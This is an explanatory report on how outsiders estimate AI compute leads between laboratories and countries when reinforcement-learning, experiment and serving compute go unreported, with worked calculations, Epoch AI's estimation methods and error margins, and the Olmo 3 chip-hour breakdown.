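# Estimating AI Leads When Reinforcement-Learning and Inference Compute Are Not Reported

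## What outside estimates of compute count and what they miss

A compute lead is the ratio of one AI laboratory's computing power, or one country's, to another's. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses or has available. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication), hours of chip time, dollars, or the equivalent number of a standard chip. Developers need compute to build AI models and then to run them for users, and a handful of companies design the chips that supply it. Laboratories publish little about how much compute they have, so most statements about who is ahead, and by how much, rest on outsiders' estimates.

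The size of the lead matters for policy. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, argued against focusing on benchmark scores, because Chinese models could catch up on those while the United States kept far more and better chips for spreading AI through its economy. Washington also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that nobody can judge how well those controls work without a credible figure for China's compute. Official bodies also rely on outside estimates. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted AI computing capacity using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, and warned readers to treat the Chinese values as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

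Analysts sometimes convert the ratio into time. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the follower's compute grows g-fold a year, the follower needs 12 × ln(R) / ln(g) months to reach the leader's current level. A twofold lead equals six months if the follower's compute quadruples every year and twelve months if it doubles. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also uses months, but to measure how long an American export rule delays Chinese firms in reaching a given level of compute. ChinaTalk leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer, on the grounds that training the most advanced models takes large clusters. The calculation also covers only compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap in what the models can do to be narrower, because a follower can copy methods that already work, train on a leader's outputs or steal a model.

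### Where a developer's compute goes

Two laboratories with equal totals can be in very different positions. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese developer complained that meeting daily demand takes up the vast majority of the compute available there, while OpenAI and others pour theirs into research on the next generation. A breakdown by purpose makes the difference visible:

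*total compute = pretraining + RL in final runs + experiments and data generation + serving + idle capacity*

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across very large datasets. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Each answer, or each sequence of actions if the task involves tools such as a web browser, is called a rollout. The final training run consists of all the stages that produce a released model. These usually include some fine-tuning on worked examples, which can be grouped with pretraining because it uses chips in much the same way.

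Experiments and data generation cover the rest of the development work, and together with the final runs they make up research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, tests of ideas before the developer commits to a final run, and models that are never released to the public. Serving compute runs finished models for users. Many writers call it inference compute, which can be confusing because "inference" means any use of a model to generate output, including rollouts. Idle capacity is unused chip time, when chips are between jobs, under repair, or waiting to be installed.

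The sum holds in chip-hours rather than FLOP, because an idle chip performs no FLOP. Since chips differ in speed, analysts first convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast low-precision format, by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100e. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under export controls. It counts for only a small fraction of an H100, but its large memory bandwidth arguably makes it the better chip for serving.

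Take an invented laboratory with 100,000 H100e at its disposal for 100 days, or 240 million H100e-hours.

| Use | Million H100e-hours | Can outsiders usually estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24 | Yes, if they know the model's size and the amount of data |
| RL in final runs | 12 | Seldom |
| Experiments and data generation | 84 | Seldom, and then mostly as a sum of money |
| Serving | 84 | Roughly, from usage or revenue |
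| Idle capacity | 36 | No |
| Total | 240 | Often, from power, spending or chip counts, with wide margins |

An analyst who could see only pretraining would account for a tenth of this laboratory's computing capacity. From the total alone, the analyst could not tell whether the laboratory used that capacity mainly for research or to serve customers.

How much calculation these chip-hours produce depends on two kinds of utilisation. Fleet utilisation is the share of installed or purchased chips that are working at a given moment, here an average of 204 out of 240, or 85%. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a workload turns into useful calculation. It is lower for RL than for pretraining because much of RL is generating text, which uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly. Denain and Wu assume ranges that include 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL. At those values,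 if the chips are H100s running at 16-bit precision, where their rated speed is about half the 8-bit figure, pretraining comes to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and RL to about 4.3 × 10^24. RL is then half the size of pretraining in chip-hours but a sixth of its size in FLOP, so applying the ratio from one unit to a pretraining total in the other gives an RL estimate that is off by a factor of three.

Denain and Wu caution that a dollar spent on experiments may buy less computation than a dollar spent on final training, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

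Estimates also depend on what is counted as training compute. The usual figure adds pretraining and post-training (RL and the other refinements after pretraining) and leaves out synthetic data generation. Epoch AI follows this convention in its own model estimates. In distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", the full compute includes training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce material for the student. The usual figure includes only the student's training. It also leaves out reward models, which score answers during RL. Legal definitions differ too. The EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not. If a developer gets its synthetic data by querying a competitor's model, the competitor performs that computation as part of serving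 its model.

### Runs and fleets

The FLOP spent on a training run are a flow, which accumulates over a period, while the chips available on a given date are a stock. Estimating the FLOP from the chips means multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, by time and by both kinds of utilisation, so an error in any of these carries through to the estimate.

National comparisons use both stocks and flows. The writer Dror Poleg charts the total estimated training FLOP each year for the models in one of Epoch's databases, divided between the United States, China and everyone else, with multinational models split equally among their countries. This measures only part of the flow of compute. A country that used most of its chips to serve models, or whose laboratories disclosed little about their models, would have a small share of the total but might still have a very large stock of chips.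 The Federal Reserve's chart shows a stock, so it covers the hardware that exists but not how it was used.

Rapid growth widens the gap between a year-end chip count and the compute available over the year. A fleet that grows at a constant percentage rate from 100,000 to 400,000 H100e over a year averages only about 216,000, so multiplying the year-end count by twelve months overstates the year's capacity almost twofold. Counts based on sales can also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI bases most of its ownership counts on the revenue of chip vendors, who may book a sale when they deliver to a server assembler. The assembler still has to build and ship the server, and the data centre has to install it, which can take weeks or months.

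### Owning, hosting and using

A chip can be owned by a company from one country, located in a second and used by a laboratory from a third. Suppose the world has one million identical chips and three countries, A, B and C. Companies from A own 700,000 chips, with 500,000 at home and 200,000 in C. Companies from B own the other 300,000 and keep them all at home. Laboratories from B also rent 150,000 of the chips in C, and laboratories from A use the rest of the chips that A's companies own.

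| Share of all chips | A | B | C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | 70% | 30% | 0% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Hosting | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Using | 55% | 45% | 0% | 1.2 to 1 |

All three leads are correct, but they matter for different purposes. The lead in hosting matters for judging whose government could seize or switch off the chips, and the lead in use matters for judging who can train and run models.

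Published estimates likewise differ in whether they measure ownership, use or hosting. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, and their "China" category leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds. ChinaTalk defines China's compute as the chips inside the country plus those that Chinese users reach remotely, which comes close to a measure of use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that estimates hosting by combining customs records with domestic production to work out where chips end up. A reader who compares these numbers without checking their definitions may mistake a difference in accounting for a factual disagreement.

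The same distinction arises in American export law. A rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover the sale of computing as a service, and Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that such remote access usually means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without ever receiving the hardware.

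In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting Chinese-headquartered companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such a company access to more than a set amount of processing power. ChinaTalk converts that threshold to about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also reach chips already in place abroad if their use changes. A chip's legal status can therefore change with its user, even if its location and owner stay the same.

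The three can differ just as easily among companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but its laboratory Google DeepMind shares them with cloud customers and with products such as search and advertising. It can also be unclear which chips a developer is "using". Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their own services, and a developer may be unable to move the chips that run its models there to research. Whether to include those chips in the developer's total depends on whether the estimate is meant to measure its business or the compute it could devote to a training run.

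### Why pretraining was easier to see

For years, pretraining was both the most visible term in the identity and the largest in the final run. It took place as one large run with a beginning and an end. The compute it requires is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens of data processed, and developers often published both numbers. Outsiders could therefore estimate the FLOP without knowing which chips the developer used or how well they ran. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining still made up nearly all of a model's training compute, so this estimate left little out.

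Outsiders have no such pair of numbers for reinforcement learning, which has since taken a growing share of compute. RL compute depends on how many problems the developer sets, how many rollouts the model makes on each, how long the rollouts are, and how much compute it takes to score them. With 200,000 problems, 16 rollouts on each and 10,000 tokens per rollout, the model writes 32 billion tokens. If an outsider knows each of those three numbers only to within a factor of two, their estimate of the total can be up to eight times too high or too low, even before accounting for scoring. A developer can also keep training the same model after release and put out one update after another, and the version numbers don't show how much RL went into each.

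The compute used for serving depends on the number of users and the length of the answers. A laboratory can serve customers on a group of chips by day and generate RL rollouts on the same chips at night. Both jobs involve a model producing tokens, so the building's electricity use does not reliably show which one is running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose the exact chips they have, so its estimates often start from power or spending. Even a developer that is open about a model may not disclose its hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose model documentation does not disclose any training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports widely describe such training.

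Outsiders have to estimate compute from the information that is available. Databases of AI models hold estimates of training FLOP for single models, and a few technical reports describe a run in enough detail to separate RL from pretraining. Company accounts show spending. Chip and power figures indicate the size of a laboratory's fleet and, with trade records, a country's. Token volumes and prices provide evidence about the compute used to serve models. Reporting rules or inspections could give outsiders access to records that developers now keep private.

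## Estimates of single models' training compute

Epoch AI's public database of AI models, which other analysts use for their charts, lists training compute in FLOP for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%). Epoch AI uses the developer's figure when the developer has published one. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, it either counts the arithmetic operations that training required or calculates compute from the chips used and the training time. It prefers counting because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores.

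### Counting operations

To process one token, a language model multiplies each of its parameters by an input value and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. During training, the software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because it calculates corrections both for the parameters and for the values that pass between the model's layers. Two FLOP forwards and four backwards make six:

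*training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these "active" parameters count.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which it released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

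The rule covers only the tokens the model learns from. In RL the model also generates the rollouts, which adds roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token generated.

### Chips and time

The hardware method starts from the machines:

*training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × rated FLOP per second × utilisation*

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large training runs. Meta also reported training Llama 2 70B for 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each rated at about 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming 40% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the count from parameters and tokens.

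For closed models, the inputs are much less reliable. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 or the hardware used to train it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, that comes to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25.

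RL makes it harder to choose a utilisation rate. If an outsider knows the total chip-hours for a final run but not how the developer split them between stages, assuming 40% utilisation throughout would overstate the FLOP, because utilisation is lower during RL.

### Benchmarks and training costs

Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. The estimate is the median of these values across all available benchmarks.

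Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors in opposite directions can compound when two estimates are compared as a ratio. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP against a true value of 7.9 × 10^24, and Meta's Llama 3 405B at 2.6 × 10^25 against 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's model used 4.8 times as much compute as Alibaba's, but the estimates put the ratio at 1.7. The direction of the error isn't stable either. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, its estimate for the 405B model was too high.

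Developers also learn to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overstate the training compute of newer ones. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute this way for that reason. It also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they answer.

When training compute is estimated from benchmark scores, comparing two models' estimates to measure a compute lead mostly compares how well the models did on tests. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates when studying how benchmark performance depends on compute.

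Training compute can also be estimated from what a run cost. Dividing the cost by the rental price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the French model Mistral Large from its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. From these it estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, and recorded 3.4 × 10^25 as its estimate.

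### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each record a label that stands for a 90% confidence interval. The label describes the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A comparison of two models has wider margins of error than either estimate alone, because both estimates can be wrong. The last column below shows those margins for two models with the same label, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

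| Label | Typical case | One model may be off by | The ratio of two may be off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reports the inputs, or only utilisation is missing | 3 times | 4.7 times |
| Likely | The hardware is known but the number format is not | 10 times | 26 times |
| Speculative | The main inputs are second-hand or guessed | 31 times | 128 times |

When two models' estimates are both labelled Likely, the model with the lower estimate may therefore have used more compute, even if the estimates differ tenfold. The uncertainty about the lead is smaller if the errors in the two estimates are correlated, for instance because Epoch AI assumed the same utilisation for both models and was wrong about both.

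### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count or the amount of data used to train it. Outsiders can roughly estimate a closed model's active parameters from its price and speed, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run and generates text more slowly on the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that this method gives an estimate of 100 billion active parameters and that OpenAI trained the model on at least 30 trillion tokens. The counting rule then gives at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. With 50 trillion tokens it gives 3 × 10^25, and with 100 trillion, 6 × 10^25.

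Any compute used for RL adds to the pretraining estimate of 3 × 10^25. The total is 3.3 × 10^25 if RL took a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and 6 × 10^25 if it took the same amount. The model's price and speed don't distinguish these cases, because RL changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about half a year earlier, requires the other method because Epoch AI has better evidence about the run's cluster and duration than about its FLOP. That evidence comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 30% to 50% utilisation, these inputs give 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The true range is probably narrower, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest values. Yet Epoch AI's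 table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which apparently comes from benchmark scores and is below the entire hardware-based range.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Most of the illustrative figures above fit that conclusion if the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. With 30 or 50 trillion tokens, GPT-5 stays below that estimate's range even if RL took as much compute as pretraining. With 100 trillion tokens and that much RL, it would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, inside the range. If the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 is right instead, GPT-5 could have used as much compute or more.

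Epoch AI attributes the drop to new methods for training models to reason. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute. The new methods made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because doing so at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experimental compute than it could spare while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI expected later models to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute again.

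OpenAI's research compute was growing in the meantime. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. It estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press projections that it calls quite uncertain. Ranking laboratories by their latest flagship model would have shown OpenAI falling back during this growth. Ranking them by their largest training run to date would have hidden the drop, but it would not have shown the growth either. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the largest run to date across all developers, so a new model below the record leaves its line flat.

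Epoch AI's table of models above 10^25 FLOP, with data to mid-2025, shows how fragile such a ranking is. These are the largest numerical estimates in it for six developers:

| Developer | Model | FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guesses from the scale of earlier models |
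| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Apparently benchmarks |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens, with training unfinished |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmarks and hardware |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Apparently benchmarks |

On these figures, xAI leads OpenAI by a factor of seven in training compute. That is a lead of almost 15 months if the follower's largest runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the most compute-intensive models. Using the hardware range for GPT-4.5 instead gives results ranging from a 12-month lead for xAI to a three-month lead for OpenAI. Google's low rank is an artefact of using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023. Epoch AI believes that Gemini 2.5 Pro also exceeded 10^25 FLOP but has no figure for it.

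### What developers disclose

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked how much developers disclose about pretraining and whether they keep disclosing it from one release to the next. They compared the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 yes-or-no criteria from Stanford University's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Four of the criteria concern compute. An AI model coded the documentation first, and both researchers then checked every entry.

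Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting the final training run's compute. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the total score fell 11 times and rose six times. For the compute criteria alone, the researchers counted six gains and ten losses. Even OLMo, a family built to be fully open, lost its credit for final training compute between versions 2 and 3, though it gained credit for naming its hardware. DeepSeek's total fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

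These results understate how well outsiders can estimate training compute. A release fails the criterion if its developer gives chip-hours without saying clearly which stage they cover, but an analyst could still use those hours. More importantly, 37 of the 41 releases disclosed the size of their training data. All of them are open models, whose parameters anyone can download and count, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token still works for most of them. The audit deliberately excludes RL, so it doesn't measure how often developers report it.

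It also contains no closed models. Islam and Zaman note that the 2025 index, which scores developers, including closed ones, found that transparency had declined again after improving in 2024, with persistent gaps on compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 table predates GPT-5 and every 2026 model. Neither source gives a training compute figure for any closed 2026 model.

### Charts that compare models

Developers often plot performance against training compute to show how efficient their own model is. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Limite 1B* for a small mathematics model from the company Paradigma. They put its training compute at 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP, one to three orders of magnitude below that of the models that match it on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

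That comparison is only fair if each point on the chart covers the same training stages. Limite has 1.04 billion parameters, and Paradigma pretrained it on 237 billion tokens, which comes to 1.48 × 10^21 FLOP by the counting rule. The published figure is about 16% higher, so it must include something else, such as part of the later training or the attention calculations that the rule ignores. The chart understates Limite's advantage if a rival model's figure covers only pretraining, and exaggerates it if the rival's figure includes a large amount of RL and Limite's does not. Prignano and colleagues explain their estimates in an appendix, but a ratio calculated from two points on the chart leaves that information out.

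Synthetic data could matter more than either, and the usual convention doesn't count the compute used to generate it. According to the report's description of the mixture, at least a third of Limite's pretraining data is text that other models wrote or rewrote. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated that third, at two FLOP per parameter per token, the generation would have taken about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, almost three times Limite's own training compute, even if the developer kept all the generated text.

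### From single models to national shares

Poleg adds up model estimates by country for each year, which combines all these gaps into a single percentage. In Epoch AI's table, 25 of the 33 models have a numerical estimate. The American estimates total about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the Chinese ones 8.4 × 10^25, a ratio of 13 to 1. Grok-3 alone makes up two fifths of the American total, and without it the ratio is 8 to 1. The eight models without a numerical estimate are all from OpenAI and Google. If each used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the ratio would be 18 to 1. Including or excluding one well-documented model and eight undocumented ones can therefore change the ratio by more than a factor of two.

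The table covers only a selection of models. Epoch AI searched exhaustively through recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware for very large runs, of which only ByteDance is Chinese. It looked more briefly at other developers and checked Chinese leaderboards for high scorers. It also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it could not rule out that they exceed it. The threshold affects countries differently. Qwen-2.5 72B falls just below it, for example, so Alibaba's compute for that model is not counted. Lowering the threshold would only partly solve this problem, because Epoch AI notes that lower-compute models are less likely to meet its criteria for inclusion or to have public documentation. A country whose laboratories train many medium-sized models will therefore have more of its total left out than a country with a few well-known,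 very large models.

Sums can also overcount. For a model built on an existing one, Epoch AI includes the original model's pretraining in the total. If a Chinese laboratory fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, the new model's record would include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta had used in the United States, and simply adding up each country's models would count that compute for both countries. An analyst can correct for this because the database names a base model for 709 entries, but the correction also requires separate figures for fine-tuning compute, which Epoch AI has for only 260 models.

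### Is training compute still a useful yardstick?

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have argued that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capability, partly because a given amount of compute no longer yields a predictable gain. Their concern is regulation, where governments use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. They estimate that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% more compute, and the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Tools such as web search add further ability with no training.

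That objection does not affect a comparison of raw compute, which makes no claim about capability. But their other point, that developers now spend a good deal of compute on work the usual sum leaves out, still applies. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget, which they call an extreme case. RL compute belongs in the sum, but it is the part outsiders know least about. At the time of writing, it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

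The same writers also argue for keeping the measure, because developers decide roughly how much compute to allocate before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across organisations. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. This defence is weaker for outsiders than for a regulator, because only the developer and its cloud provider hold the records an audit needs. Still, model size and data are public for most open models, and nothing comparable exists for experiments or serving. Training compute is therefore the best-documented part of a developer's total, and for open models the pretraining figures are fairly reliable. The writers suggest that policymakers could also look at whole organisations instead of single models, which would avoid the need to decide which computation belongs to which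 model.

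## Published training runs and the size of reinforcement-learning compute

A model's size and one token count are enough to estimate its pretraining compute. Estimating its RL compute takes up to three token counts: the tokens the model generates, the tokens a scoring model reads, and the tokens used in training updates. These counts can differ because developers often discard some rollouts before training.

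### Calculating RL compute

Let N be the active parameters of the model in training. As in the counting rule for pretraining, a forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and learning from a token takes 6N in all. Writing a token takes one forward pass. If a second model with M active parameters reads the answers in order to score them, it performs about 2M FLOP for each token it reads. Together:

*RL FLOP ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on + 2M × tokens read by a scoring model*

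*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses much the same three-way split. Some developers also run a reference model, a frozen earlier copy used to keep the new version from drifting too far. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts this as another 2N per token.

Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters writes 32 billion tokens of rollouts, a simple program checks the answers, and the developer trains once on every token. Generation takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and training takes 5.8 × 10^21, for a total of 7.7 × 10^21, or 8N per token. A scoring model of the same size that read every token would add 1.9 × 10^21.

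If the developer discards half the rollouts, generation takes the same compute, learning takes half as much, and the total falls to 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. An outsider applying the 8N rule would overestimate the total by 60% if they knew only the number of generated tokens, and underestimate it by 20% if they knew only the number of tokens trained on.

Developers discard some rollouts because they carry no information. In GRPO, the widely used algorithm with which DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the model answers each problem several times and the software compares each score with the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that generated answers to three times as many problems as each training step used. If the answers are equally long, that method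 takes 12N floating-point operations per token trained on instead of 8N.

Compute also depends on the choice of algorithm. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) contrasts GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that also trains a "value model" to predict scores. A value model as large as the main model would add about 6N per token, raising the total from 8N to 14N. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added parameters, but it saves less compute than that might suggest because each pass still runs through the whole model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes by default that at least 85% of the update compute remains.

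The formula therefore requires not only the number of problems and the number and length of the rollouts, but also the share of rollouts discarded, the number of times the software trains on each one, and the size of any scoring model. Outsiders usually have none of these figures for closed models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* covers a model for which most were public, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft disclosed that it trained the model for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Epoch AI estimated the rollout length from the visual midpoint of a graph, about 10,000 tokens, which gives a total of 460 million tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on those tokens comes to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 5 × 10^19 if generation is included.

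### What Olmo 3 cost to train

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons at length first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours and energy used in every stage of development, including the experiments. No comparable breakdown exists for any leading closed model.

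Training the 32B base model that both versions share took 1,120,912 H100 GPU-hours, including pretraining, two further stages on selected data and long documents, and fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. The stages specific to the Think version took another 96,561 hours, about 9% as much. Almost all of that was RL, with 68,500 hours for generating rollouts and 27,400 for learning from them. The remaining 661 hours went to preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

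The Instruct version started from the same base and needed only 7,128 chip-hours, of which RL took 5,706. Think used almost seventeen times as many chip-hours for RL. The trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct, because Think, the reasoning model, wrote longer answers and trained for more steps. Since both models came from the same pretraining run, even a perfect estimate of pretraining compute would not have shown which one the institute had built.

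Generating rollouts was the bottleneck in reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 eight-chip servers to generate rollouts and eight more to train on them. In one representative run, a training step took about 1,000 seconds, of which learning accounted for 125. Morrison and colleagues put the trainer chips' idle time at about 75%. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768.

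Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy for Think-specific post-training to generation. That figure is partly an estimate, because the energy they list for generation equals its chip-hours multiplied by a round 600 watts and by their allowance for servers and cooling. The trainer chips, by contrast, drew 130 to 220 watts. If each generating chip drew 400 watts, generation's share of the energy would be 82%. Its share of chip-hours is 71%.

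Experiments took far more compute than the final runs. Development, which includes failed runs and tests of data and settings, accounted for 82.2% of all GPU-hours, or 6.85 million out of 8.34 million. These are the totals for both sizes and both versions:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | All hours per final-run hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 40 |
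| Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 366,904 | 23,240 | 16 |
| RL | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 5.6 |

The final RL runs used 9% as many chip-hours as the final pretraining runs. With experiments included, RL used 35% as many chip-hours as pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues explain that post-training theory is less developed than pretraining theory, so they had to find good settings for each base model by trial and error. An outsider who knew only about the final RL runs would have missed eleven twelfths of the institute's RL compute.

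The totals also exclude the generation of synthetic training data, which took about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a government supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues report those hours separately because Frontier's AMD chips are not equivalent to H100s.

### How the RL share depends on the unit

From the trainer's 18.7 billion tokens, we can compare RL with pretraining in FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 32B model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12), or 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. Learning from the RL tokens took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and generating them took another 1.2 × 10^21. The total of 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP is 0.45% of pretraining compute. The next table compares this with other measures of the same model.

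| Unit | Base model | Later stages | Later stages as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 47 days | 9 days (all post-training of the first release) | 19% |
| H100-hours | 1,120,912 | 96,561 (Think preference tuning and RL) | 8.6% |
| Data-centre energy | 1,515 MWh | 98 MWh (Think preference tuning and RL) | 6.5% |
| FLOP | 1.06 × 10^24 (pretraining only) | 4.8 × 10^21 (RL only) | 0.45% |

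Slight differences in the stages the rows cover explain little of the spread. RL alone took 9.1% as many chip-hours as pretraining alone, twenty times the equivalent ratio in FLOP. The difference comes from utilisation. The pretraining run, interruptions included, used about 28% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed for useful calculation, while the RL run used about 1.4%.

One reason is the idle trainer. Another is that a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory for each, whereas in pretraining it processes thousands of tokens together. The two shares are related by a simple rule:

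*RL share in FLOP = RL share in chip-hours × RL utilisation ÷ pretraining utilisation*

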